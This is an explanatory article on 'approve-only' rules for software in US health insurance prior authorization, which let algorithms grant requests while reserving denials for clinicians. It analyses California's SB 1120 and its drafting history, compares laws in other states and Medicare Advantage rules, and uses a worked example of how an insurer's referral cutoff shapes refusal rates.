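# Rules that let algorithms approve but never deny

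## What does it mean to let software approve but not deny?

An approve-only rule lets software grant a request by itself but allows only a person to refuse it. Legislatures and agencies have written such rules, and some companies follow them voluntarily, mostly where requests arrive faster than staff can read them, such as in visa offices, benefit agencies, lenders, and health insurers. The best-known example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which forbids health insurers to let software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Four states passed bills against AI refusals in health insurance in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

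The health policy analyst Camm Epstein told Undark (2026) that AI should make "appropriate care easier to approve, not necessary care easier to deny." Most people will agree, but the practical effects of a rule that lets software approve but not deny depend on details the slogan leaves out. Health insurance is a good place to see those details because insurers have automated approvals for years.

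### One patient's request

Ana, an invented patient, has had knee pain for two months since a fall, and her doctor wants an MRI scan. American insurers often require prior authorization for advanced imaging, which means they decide whether to cover a scan before it is done. The *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, describes the usual steps. The doctor's office submits the request. The insurer checks that Ana has current coverage and that the scan needs authorization, then compares the request with its clinical guidelines. It approves the request in full, approves part of it, or refuses it. Ana or her doctor may then appeal, usually to the insurer first and then to an outside reviewer.

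The insurer can turn Ana down for two reasons. Her policy may exclude that kind of care, whatever the state of her knee. Or the policy may cover MRI scans, but the insurer concludes that Ana does not need one. The second reason is about medical necessity, or whether care is clinically appropriate for the patient. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2280*, in force since January 2026, defines medically necessary care as what a prudent physician would provide. The care must follow accepted standards, be appropriate in type, frequency, extent, site and duration, and not mainly serve someone's finances or convenience.

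Insurers also review medical necessity while a patient is in hospital, and again when the bill arrives. Review at any of these stages is called utilization review, and prior authorization is the part that comes before care. According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, almost all the state laws that apply utilization review standards to AI concern these reviews. They do not necessarily cover administrative refusals, such as a finding that the policy excludes the treatment. So a state can have an approve-only rule and still allow insurers to let software turn Ana down on the ground that her plan does not cover the scan.

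Software may well review Ana's request before a person does. KFF notes that decision trees that generate approvals have existed in health insurance administration for some time. The doctor's office enters her symptoms, how long she has had them and what treatments she has tried. If the entries meet the insurer's criteria, the software approves the scan. Otherwise, an approve-only system refers the case to a person.

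### Four choices in the design

Anyone who writes an approve-only rule has to decide who may approve, who may deny, where the unapproved cases go, and what happens if nobody acts in time.

Granting is usually the loosest of the four. In North Dakota, an authorization is a determination by the reviewing organization that a service meets its requirements, and the statute does not require a clinician to make it. The statute does require that any refusal be made by a licensed physician or pharmacist with experience treating the patient's condition. It never mentions software, but Government Technology's *North Dakota Law Expected to Curb AI Influence in Health Care* reasonably presented it as a check on AI, since reserving refusals for physicians and pharmacists rules out refusals by a program. A program may still approve requests because the statute does not prohibit it.

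The drafter must also decide what counts as a denial. An adverse decision can be an outright refusal, but it can also reduce, delay or end something a person asked for or already has. If the rule covers only outright refusals, software can still approve six sessions of physical therapy when the doctor asked for twelve.

Cases the software doesn't approve can go straight to a physician, to a nurse who may approve but not deny, or back to the doctor's office with a request for more records. The route affects how long Ana waits and how much expertise her case gets before anyone denies it.

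The last choice, what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline, is probably the most consequential. In North Dakota, the law treats the service as authorized. The federal regulation for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, treats it as denied. As reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the regulation provides that a failure to give timely notice "itself constitutes an adverse organization determination", which the patient may appeal. The California Legislature made a missed deadline subject to a possible penalty, but did not make approval or denial automatic.

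These defaults determine who bears the consequences of a backlog. If an understaffed reviewer in North Dakota misses the deadline, the request is approved. If an understaffed Medicare Advantage plan misses its deadline, the request is denied without a human decision, even though federal rules require a health care professional to review the plan's denials on medical necessity. The Medicare default does help the patient in one way, since she can appeal the denial instead of waiting for a decision.

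### A thousand requests

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests like Ana's. The software approves 700 and refers the other 300 to people, who approve 180 and refuse 120. In total, 880 patients get their scan. The insurer has complied with the rule because a person made every refusal.

Now suppose the insurer makes the software stricter, so that it approves only 500 requests. The reviewers refuse the same 120 as before, plus 30 of the 200 that the software used to approve. Or suppose the insurer relaxes the software until it approves 850, including 50 that the reviewers would have refused.

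| Software setting | Software approves | Software refers | People approve | People refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 850 | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Original | 700 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Strict | 500 | 500 | 350 | 150 |

The patients and the rule are the same in each row, but the strict setting yields more than twice as many refusals as the relaxed one. If the software approves a share *a* of all requests and people refuse a share *r* of the rest, the overall refusal rate is (1 − *a*) × *r*. In the original case that is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent. An approve-only rule requires that people make all the refusals, but it sets neither *a* nor *r*. The refusal rate cannot exceed 1 − *a*, because people cannot refuse what the software has already approved, but the insurer chooses that limit.

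In 2024 ProPublica described an approve-only system at EviCore, a company owned by the insurer Cigna that handles prior authorization for plans covering about 100 million people. An algorithm can approve a request automatically but cannot refuse one. It sends doubtful requests to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial. Former employees said that the algorithm scores each request for its chance of approval and that the company could move the cutoff, a mechanism some insiders called "the dial". Few requests went to review when the cutoff was 75 percent, but many more did at 95 percent, and more reviews led to more denials.

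Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care and to reduce paperwork. Even if that is true, the former employees' account could be too, because a company can raise its refusals by approving fewer requests automatically. In Arkansas, which publishes the figures, EviCore had turned down almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7 percent for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. The comparison is rough, since EviCore specializes in expensive procedures, where one would expect more refusals anyway. But the Arkansas figure shows that a company can refuse many requests even if its software never does. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that raising or lowering the amount of manual review did not appear to violate any standard, though contracts that reward lower spending troubled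 him.

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide to the evidence for policymakers, gives a refusal rate of 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals and won 80.7 percent of those appeals. So out of every 1,000 requests, insurers refused about 77, patients or their doctors appealed about 9 of those refusals, and about 7 of the appeals succeeded.

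An approve-only law might change little if insurers' account of themselves is right. In June 2025 the industry made a public pledge, which its trade association, AHIP, set out in *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025). In the wording that Medical Economics printed, insurers will answer at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, provided the paperwork is complete, and medical professionals will continue to review every request that a plan does not approve for clinical reasons, "a standard already in place". This amounts to a promise that software may approve but not deny. Practice has not always matched that promise, however. KFF reports a federal case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without judging medical necessity for each patient. The case ended in a settlement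 and a compensation fund. An approve-only law would restrict a company that did this.

### How much may the software contribute?

So far the rule has concerned only the final refusal, but software can do a lot before then. For example, it might give Ana's request a low score, note that her file shows no physical therapy, and send both the score and the note to a reviewing physician.

If the rule only bars software from issuing the refusal, the physician can read the note, agree with it and sign without opening the rest of the file.

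Under a sole-basis rule, software may contribute to a refusal but may not be its only ground. The physician now needs a reason of her own, which in practice means looking at Ana's records. But this rule alone does not specify who must issue the refusal, so software might still send the letter if something besides its own output supported the result. Illinois closes that gap by also restricting who may refuse. According to KFF's summary of its law, only a "clinical peer" may refuse on medical necessity, and the insurer may not rely solely on an automated process.

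The strictest version bars software from contributing at all, so that neither the score nor the note may reach the physician.

One Texas bill went through several of these wordings within five months. When a senator filed it in January 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) barred AI as the "sole basis" of a refusal and reserved the judgment of medical necessity for physicians and other licensed providers. In March a legislative committee substituted a far stricter text, under which insurers could not use automated systems "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a refusal. The version that both chambers had passed by late May, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, dropped the words about suggesting and assisting and says that such a system may not "make, wholly or partly," an adverse determination.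 Lawyers could argue either way about whether software partly makes a refusal when a doctor adopts its recommendation.

The strictest wording, "in any way to suggest," poses a practical problem because a referral itself gives the reviewer information. In the example of 1,000 requests, a reviewer who opens a referred file knows that the software declined to approve it, even if the score is hidden, and 40 percent of such files end in refusal, compared with 12 percent of all requests. To follow the wording literally, an insurer would have to either mix ordinary requests into the reviewers' pile or stop approving requests automatically, which would deprive patients of the fast approvals the design was meant to provide.

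### Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals

A wrongful refusal denies someone who qualifies, and a wrongful grant approves someone who does not. Under an approve-only rule, software can issue a wrongful grant on its own, but a wrongful refusal can happen only if a person agrees to it.

Both happen on a large scale. Federal auditors found in 2022 that 13 percent of the Medicare Advantage denials they reviewed met Medicare's coverage rules, according to AcademyHealth. At that rate, about 16 of the 120 refusals in the example would be wrongful. Traditional Medicare, by contrast, requires prior authorization for very little, and its spending on skin substitutes (bandage-like products for wounds) rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans restricted the same products and spent about 93 percent less on clinically similar patients. Some of that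 gap may be care that patients needed, but probably not most of it.

Whether an approve-only system protects applicants depends partly on what it replaces. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR, which tests AI-assisted review of selected services in six states and leaves denials to licensed clinicians. This safeguard is much like the one in approve-only laws, but the pilot also adds a review step that wasn't there before, so patients may well face more refusals.

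It is not always clear who qualified, either. ProPublica described the case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio with heart trouble. EviCore twice refused his doctor's request for a catheter examination of his heart and later approved a cheaper stress test. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Of four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted, three thought the catheter examination was appropriate and one would not have recommended it. One of the experts said the examination might have saved Cupp's life if it had been done when his doctor first ordered it.

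If the refusal was a mistake, no appeal could have repaired it. Cases like Cupp's suggest the most natural justification for the approve-only rule, which is that a person should answer for a decision nobody can undo. But many refusals can be reversed, as when an insurer pays a disputed bill six months late, and some approvals can't, as when a surgeon performs an operation the patient never needed. For irreversible approvals, the same reasoning would favor a block-only rule, under which software may stop something by itself but only a person may let it proceed. Do lawmakers apply the approve-only rule to refusals because the harm is irreversible, or for some other reason? And how do institutions and applicants get around the rule, given that EviCore could change its refusals by moving a cutoff while a doctor still signed every one?

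## What does California's 2024 law require, and may software still approve?

California's SB 1120, which bans software refusals in health insurance, took effect in January 2025. It is less clear whether software may still approve care, because legislators rewrote the bill's central paragraph a week before the final votes, and one of the new sentences has two plausible readings. Under the narrow reading, Ana's insurer may let a program approve her MRI scan, but under the broad one, a clinician must review her file even if nobody doubts that she needs it.

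### The older rule for staff

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) adds the software provisions to two existing sections of state law. One covers health care service plans, which the Department of Managed Health Care regulates, and the other covers health insurers, which the Department of Insurance regulates. Employers that pay for their workers' care themselves largely fall outside both. The two sections differ little, so the one on health care service plans can represent both here.

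That section treated approvals and refusals differently even before it mentioned software. Under subdivision (d), when "health plan personnel" approve a request, the plan must tell the doctor. Under subdivision (e), only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. So a clerk with a checklist could approve Ana's scan but could not refuse it. No sentence expressly grants the clerk the power to approve, but subdivision (d) implies it and subdivision (e) doesn't restrict it.

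A plan's approval notice only has to specify the service, but a refusal must give the reasons, the criteria and the clinical grounds. The doctor's copy of a refusal must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

The rule for staff seems to date from around 2000, since the section applies its provisions on retrospective review to care that patients received from January 1, 2000. Its age may explain a gap in it. Subdivision (e) restricts any "individual" who is not a qualified clinician, and a program is not an individual. An insurer could have tried to argue that the old rule stopped a clerk, but not a computer, from refusing Ana's scan. SB 1120 rules out that argument.

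### Duties on every tool

The new subdivision (k) applies whenever a plan uses an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity, or hires a company that does, such as EviCore. The law defines artificial intelligence, but the definition matters little because "other software tool" is broad enough to cover a simple decision tree.

The plan must ensure the tool meets eleven conditions. The tool has to base its determination, "as applicable", on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the doctor presents and other relevant information in the record. It may not rely solely on a group dataset. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, shows how group data can mislead. A hospital trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk, and one of the most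 accurate models recommended outpatient care for people with asthma. Asthmatics in the data were less likely to die, but only because hospitals automatically gave them extra care.

The plan must also disclose in its written policies that it uses the tool, keep the tool open to state inspection, and periodically review the tool's performance. The tool may not discriminate unlawfully or "supplant health care provider decisionmaking", and the plan may not use patient data beyond its stated purpose.

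The last and strangest condition requires the plan to ensure that the tool "does not directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee", with no threshold and no exception for honest mistakes. Taken literally, this covers wrongful approvals as well as wrongful denials. If software approves an unnecessary operation that injures the patient, the plan has arguably broken the law. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called SB 1120 "both prescriptive and vague", and this condition illustrates the vagueness.

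Even if software may approve requests, the condition on evidence limits how it can do so. A program that approved every knee scan from the billing code, without any information about the patient, would be hard to reconcile with that condition. A program that used the symptoms and earlier treatments Ana's doctor had entered would be much more likely to comply.

### What software may not do

A short paragraph after these conditions contains the main prohibition. Its first sentence bars the tool from denying, delaying or modifying care "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity." The ban on modifying care means software may not cut twelve sessions of physical therapy to six on the ground that the patient doesn't need the rest.

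The phrase "in whole or in part" describes the reasons for the refusal. If the insurer turns Ana down partly because her policy excludes the scan and partly because she doesn't need it, software may not issue the refusal. If the only reason is the exclusion, this paragraph of the law doesn't apply. In the text Texas legislators passed in 2025, the similar phrase "wholly or partly" describes how much the software contributes. The California sentence has no wording about that, so it does not clearly stop a program from scoring Ana's request or recommending that a physician refuse it.

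"Delay" is harder to interpret. When software refers Ana's request to a person, she waits longer than if the software had approved it. If that counted as a delay, no approve-only system could operate in California, because such a system can only refer doubtful cases. The rest of the section suggests a narrower meaning. It gives plans up to five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one, after they receive the information they need. It also groups delays with denials and modifications as decisions that the plan must explain in writing. If a reviewer decides the request within the deadline, the referral looks more like a step toward a decision than a decision to delay. A plan would have a much weaker defense if its software left requests in a queue past the deadline.

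### One sentence, two readings

The sentence after the prohibition on software says that a "determination of medical necessity shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another competent licensed professional. The clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances. A physician who adopted the software's recommendation without opening Ana's file would therefore break the law, although the law sets no minimum time for a review.

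The broad reading takes this sentence literally. On this reading, a program that compares Ana's symptoms with the guidelines and approves her scan has determined that the scan is medically necessary. Some legal summaries are worded this broadly. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) says that only a licensed physician or health care professional may make a medical necessity determination. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* describes a ban on AI tools making such determinations.

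The rest of the statute fits poorly with the broad reading. The sentence reserves determinations for clinicians "as provided in subdivision (e)", which is the old rule about who may deny or modify a request and has never restricted approvals. The condition on evidence also presupposes that a tool reviewing medical necessity makes a "determination" of its own. Since the tool may not deny, delay or modify care, the obvious remaining determination is an approval. And if only clinicians could decide a request either way, legislators would have had little reason to list denying, delaying and modifying in the sentence before.

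The broad reading also has an odd consequence for staff, because subdivision (d) is still written as though plan personnel approve requests. If the new sentence restricts only software, a clerk may approve Ana's scan using a paper checklist, but a program using the same checklist may not. If the sentence restricts everyone, legislators used a subdivision about software to end the clerk's power to approve requests, and left subdivision (d) in place.

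Some of these objections to the broad reading have possible answers, though the narrow reading requires fewer such answers. The reference to subdivision (e) may only identify which professionals qualify. A tool's "determination" may mean any output, including a recommendation to a physician. The paragraph also opens with "Notwithstanding paragraph (1)", so it prevails over the conditions on tools wherever they conflict.

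The choice greatly affects clinicians' workload and patients' waiting times. Suppose a clinician needs five minutes per file. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the software approved 700 and referred 300, which would take clinicians 25 hours to review. On the broad reading, they would have to review all 1,000, which would take about 83 hours. The 700 patients whose requests were never in doubt would have to wait for a reviewer, and the extra reviews would also delay decisions on the doubtful cases.

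An insurer might avoid some of that work by no longer requiring prior authorization for certain care, such as knee scans. Nobody would then have to determine whether Ana's scan was necessary before she had it. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, pursued a similar idea the following year. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, he complained that insurers could still require approval for routine care that they commonly approve, and presented SB 306, a bill meant to reduce the resulting delays.

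### How the sentence got there

The bill originally covered approvals as well as refusals. *Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024), the February 2024 version, required a licensed physician to supervise AI tools that informed decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" requests. Supervising a tool is a looser duty than making each decision, so even this version did not clearly rule out automatic approval. A plan might have complied by putting its medical director in charge of the program.

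By April 15 the California Legislature had struck the supervision clause. The amended bill required a clinician to make any "denial, delay, or modification" based on medical necessity and no longer mentioned approvals in that requirement. The bill kept this approach through the spring and summer.

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 1120* (2024) show that the ambiguity arrived in late August. On August 22, a single sentence required a clinician to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care. On August 23, legislators split it in two. The first part directly prohibited software from denying, delaying or modifying care. The second kept the requirement for a clinician but applied it to "A determination of medical necessity".

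| Version (2024) | What the text reserves for a clinician | Does it cover approvals? |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | Supervising AI that informs decisions to approve, modify or deny | Yes |
| April 15 | Any denial, delay or modification | No |
| August 22 | Any decision to deny, delay or modify | No |
| August 23 and final | Any "determination of medical necessity" | Unclear |

This history can support either reading. Legislators replaced a phrase that plainly covered only refusals with a wider one, and courts often assume that a change of wording is deliberate. But nobody seems to have announced a change of policy. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), which senators received for the final vote, lists the Assembly's amendments in some detail, down to an exemption from state contracting rules, but does not mention a new limit on approvals. A ban on automatic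 approval would have been among the most expensive provisions in the bill for insurers, and it's hard to believe that the analysts would have left it out if they had noticed one. More likely, the drafters wanted to address software directly and did not see that the leftover sentence had become broader.

### What each side wanted

The bill's supporters mostly talked about denials. In a statement quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Becker warned that wrongful denials based on algorithms could lead to serious health consequences and even death. The committee cited a lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off rehabilitative care. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy argued specifically for "physician supervision of denials". Becker also said the bill would not discourage companies from using the technology.

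The bill's sponsor, the California Medical Association, described it more broadly than its text, writing that a physician or other provider would have final approval of "any utilization review decisions" that AI made or assisted. The committee's summary also still referred to physicians supervising AI decisions that "approve, modify, or deny" care, although legislators had removed that language in April. These passages offer some support for the broad reading of the bill's intent, but they describe the text loosely.

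Some of the supporters' reasons apply to approvals too. Scott (2024), in *SB 1120 (Becker)*, a letter to the governor from the California Hospital Association, worried that automated tools might not recognize a patient's unique circumstances. Becker similarly argued, in a statement printed in the Mountain View Voice, that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's medical history or needs. If so, it cannot fully understand whether Ana needs a scan, even when it approves one. To justify restricting only refusals, supporters also need Becker's other claim, that wrongful refusals do serious harm, and some reason to think that wrongful approvals do less harm.

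Three insurance associations, including AHIP, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They said that insurers had used automated tools for years, that nobody relied on the tools alone to make these decisions, and that health professionals monitored them. They objected mainly to the April version's requirement that anyone reviewing a refusal have "the same or similar specialty" as the doctor who made the request. Under that version, if an orthopedic surgeon had ordered Ana's scan, even an internist who knew knees well could not have refused it. The associations argued that existing law already required competent reviewers and let patients take disputes to independent medical review, so a specialty requirement would only add costs.

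They asked legislators to delete the whole paragraph, which also reserved refusals for clinicians, but their argument was about the specialty requirement. Legislators deleted that requirement and kept the rest. The final law requires only that the reviewer be competent to evaluate the clinical issues, as the older rule already did.

### What the regulators have told insurers

The Department of Managed Health Care adopted the narrow wording within three months. Its letter to every plan it regulates, *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (Phillips, 2024), restated the disputed sentence as a rule about "denials, delays and/or modifications". Plans had to affirm by March 21, 2025, that only qualified clinicians would make those decisions. A plan whose software approves requests automatically can truthfully affirm this. Molina Healthcare of California had already described the clinician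 requirement in the same terms in a November 2024 notice to doctors, *Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage*.

The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both sentences of the paragraph almost word for word and does not discuss approvals, perhaps because the department wrote it for another purpose. SB 1120 provides for state guidance within a year of new federal rules on these tools, and federal officials published rules against discrimination in health care on May 6, 2024. The department dated its guidance May 5, 2025, and devoted much of it to those rules.

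A year later, the California Department of Insurance told insurers in its *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026) that they may not use software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. If they use software for "other" utilization review functions, they must meet the law's conditions. Approving a request is most naturally one of those other functions. But the department warned insurers not to rely on the instructions as legal authority, and Phillips advised plans to consult their own lawyers. Insurers can reasonably go on approving requests automatically, but a court could still take the broad view.

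Both regulators may impose administrative penalties for each failure to meet a requirement, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A health care service plan that willfully breaks the law commits a crime. The Department of Managed Health Care must also check compliance during its periodic onsite surveys of plans and discuss the results in its reports. The law applies to coverage under Medi-Cal, California's program for people with low incomes, only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs. Phillips noted in December 2024 that the state had not yet obtained them, and then wrote that Medi-Cal plans would "therefore" have to demonstrate compliance until further notice, but may have accidentally left out the word "not".

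Much of the routine oversight depends on what insurers report about themselves. The Department of Managed Health Care asked plans whether and how they or their contractors use software to review medical necessity. The Department of Insurance told insurers to file their current policies, which the public can read, by August 1, 2026, and to describe their actual procedures instead of copying the statute. These filings should show whether an insurer approves requests automatically. But neither department asks what share of requests the software approves or how the insurer sets the cutoff for referral, so the filings might not show a change like the one former EviCore employees described.

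## How do other American health insurance rules draw the line?

Washington State and Illinois let software approve care by itself, settling a question that California's legislators left open. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), algorithms "may be used to process and approve prior authorization requests" but may not deny care on medical necessity without human review. If Ana lived in Seattle, a program could approve her scan without anyone first having to interpret the word "determination."

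Most other states restrict refusals without mentioning approvals, so insurers may automate approvals. The laws differ more in how much software may contribute to a refusal. *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) lists seven new laws from that year. *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana failed.

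### Laws about who refuses

Until 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Utilization review program registration*, a section of the state's managed care law, let only a health care professional determine medical necessity, for approvals and refusals alike. California's law would do much the same on the broad reading. Since January 2025, "an accredited algorithmic automated process" may also certify that care is necessary, but only a clinical peer, usually a clinician in the same or a similar specialty, may refuse it, which is a narrower group than before.

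Insurers have this freedom only if physicians with relevant board certifications set all the criteria the program uses and verify that its results match them. The section also expressly allows accredited software to refer a case to a clinical peer "for a potential adverse determination". Illinois insurers therefore don't have to worry, as Californian ones might, that a referral counts as a forbidden delay.

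The Illinois General Assembly's companion section, *Health care services appeals, complaints, and external independent reviews*, repeats that only a clinical peer may refuse coverage, even when an insurer uses software. Neither section expressly stops the peer from adopting the software's recommendation.

Georgia's wording is looser. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, which takes effect in January 2027, software may "participate in decision-making processes" but may not issue a refusal until a qualified person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". Read literally, this lets the software send the refusal once the review is over, and the peer need only have taken part. The software may not "supersede" the peer's judgment, however, so an insurer could hardly send a refusal that the peer opposed. In an earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly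 had used a sole-basis rule instead. (Readers who look the law up may find it under the wrong number, since Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, list it as SB 544.)

The Minnesota Legislature put its rule in *H.F. No. 4188*, a long commerce bill that also covers virtual currency and travel insurance. According to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* (2026), insurers may not use AI or automated processing to issue a refusal, and a physician with a Minnesota license and the same specialty as the treating provider, or a similar one, must review and issue each refusal. In another summary, the association, which lobbied for the rule, describes a ban on refusals "by automated processing alone". That sounds weaker, but the difference matters little if a physician has to issue every refusal.

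### Laws that require another reason

Nebraska restricts both who can deny care and how far a denial can rely on AI. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) requires a physician to make every adverse determination on prior authorization, except that a clinical peer may do so if the person who requested the care is not a physician. Under a separate section, an AI-based algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

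It is hard to define what would count as a second basis. A physician who glances at Ana's file and agrees with the software's recommendation can say that her own judgment was a second basis, and a regulator would struggle to disprove it.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law doesn't mention AI, but its wording covers recommendations from software, nurses and contractors alike, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by having another employee pass on the software's conclusion. An earlier version barred insurers from using AI to deny care for any reason involving medical judgment, and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a request without reviewing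 it individually. The final text omits both provisions. Utah's SB 319 follows Arizona's approach from January 2027, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

Iowa lets software give each request an "initial review", but under the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635*, AI may not be the sole basis of a decision to "deny, delay, or downgrade" a request on medical necessity. An insurer downgrades a request by substituting a lower-level service or by moving an urgent request into the ordinary queue. If Ana's doctor marks her request as urgent, software alone may not decide that she can wait. From January 2027, a physician in the same or a similar specialty must also make and sign any refusal of another physician's request. California's insurers persuaded legislators there to remove this kind of specialty requirement.

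The Washington law has different rules for "artificial intelligence" and "algorithms", which leads to an odd result. Artificial intelligence, defined as machine learning and related technologies, may not be "the sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, whether or not the decision concerns medical necessity. The ban on refusals by algorithms covers only decisions about medical necessity. Read literally, the law allows an insurer to use an old-fashioned decision tree to refuse Ana's scan because her policy excludes it, but not to use a machine learning system alone to refuse it for the same reason.

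In Washington, the person reviewing a request must do more than sign a denial. The reviewer has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, and the insurer must disclose the credentials of whoever had clinical oversight of a denial. The Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) quotes Senator Tina Orwall, the bill's sponsor, as saying that "only physicians should have the power" to deny care, but the law also lets other licensed health professionals deny requests within their scope of practice.

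### The Texas wording and the stricter drafts

Texas has the strictest of these laws. For plans issued or renewed since January 2026, an automated decision system may not "make, wholly or partly," a refusal. If a physician adopts a low score from the software, the software has arguably made part of the refusal.

The act's definitions support a narrower reading of the prohibition. The Texas Legislature defined an automated decision system as an algorithm that can "make, suggest, or recommend" determinations, but used only "make" in the prohibition. Legislators had removed suggesting and recommending from an earlier version of the prohibition, so they probably meant to allow both. "Partly" might then cover narrower cases, such as software that sets the number of therapy sessions after a physician has decided to approve fewer than the doctor requested. The act also permits software for "administrative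 support", which an insurer could easily say includes sorting requests for physicians.

A ban on any contribution by algorithms has failed in Minnesota too. One bill would have prohibited AI in utilization review. It would have required a physician reviewing a refusal on appeal to attest in writing that nobody had used AI, and would have voided any refusal that broke this rule. Another bill originally barred insurers from using software in any decision "to approve or deny" a request.

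By February 2026 legislators had limited the second bill to AI refusals. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Panel hears bill to ban AI denials of health insurance prior authorizations* reports that Dan Endreson of the Minnesota Council of Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, welcomed the limit at a hearing and said that plans used AI "to get us to a 'yes' as fast as possible". In May, the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* (2026) said the surviving language left insurers free to approve care with AI.

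California's bill also covered approvals at first. Doctors' groups in these debates wanted a clinician behind every refusal, and insurers wanted to keep their fast approvals. An approve-only rule satisfies both, which may help explain how easily some of these laws passed. Washington's legislators passed theirs by votes of 49 to 0 and 94 to 0. They said they wanted professionals to remain responsible for "determinations regarding treatments" and to prevent inappropriate determinations that could affect patients' health. That purpose is broader than their rule, which lets algorithms approve even though a wrongful approval could also affect a patient's health.

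The table sorts the eight laws by how much they restrict software's role in a refusal. The operative words for Minnesota come from the medical association's summary.

| Strength | State | Operative words | Who refuses | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software may not issue the refusal alone | Illinois | "Only a clinical peer may make adverse determinations" | Clinical peer | Expressly allowed, with accreditation |
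| | Georgia, SB 444 | "shall not issue an adverse determination" before human review | Qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Software may "participate" in decisions |
| | Minnesota, HF 4188 | "may not be used to issue an adverse determination" | Physician in the same or a closely related specialty | No restriction |
| Software may not be the only ground | Nebraska, LB 77 | "shall not be the sole basis" | Physician, or sometimes a clinical peer | No mention |
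| | Iowa, HF 2635 | not the "sole basis" to "deny, delay, or downgrade" | Physician or clinical peer in a similar specialty | Software may give an "initial review" |
| | Arizona, HB 2175 | "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source" | Medical director | No mention |
| | Washington, SB 5395 | "shall not be the sole means used to deny, delay, or modify" | Licensed physician or health professional | Expressly allowed |
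| Software may not make any part of the refusal | Texas, SB 815 | "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | Not specified in the new section | No mention |

Nebraska's other provisions may affect patients as much as its sole-basis rule. If an insurer misses a deadline, the request counts as approved. The insurer may not withdraw an approval for care that the patient receives within 60 days, unless the patient has lost eligibility. It must also pay a doctor in its network for approved care, with exceptions for cases such as deliberate misrepresentation or late filing. An insurer whose software wrongly approves Ana's scan will therefore usually have to pay for it. That gives insurers a reason to make the software cautious about approving requests, and the law doesn't limit how many cases they send to human reviewers.

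Some states now collect figures on AI's role in denials. Washington's insurers must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI "aided", according to the National Law Review. Silverboard and colleagues describe a Maryland law that requires insurers to report quarterly on the number of adverse decisions and whether they used AI or other software in making them. Insurers may count differently. Suppose a program does not approve Ana's request and sends it to a physician, who denies it without seeing any score. One insurer could report that AI played no part, while another could count every referred case. Like California's filings, neither state's figures would show how many requests software approved.

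### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Under 2023 federal regulations, KFF explains, a Medicare Advantage plan may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. According to Silverboard and colleagues, further guidance from February 2024 allows plans to use AI to assist with prior authorization, but the tool must take account of the patient's condition and her doctor's treatment recommendation. It may not rely on a dataset that leaves out her specific circumstances.

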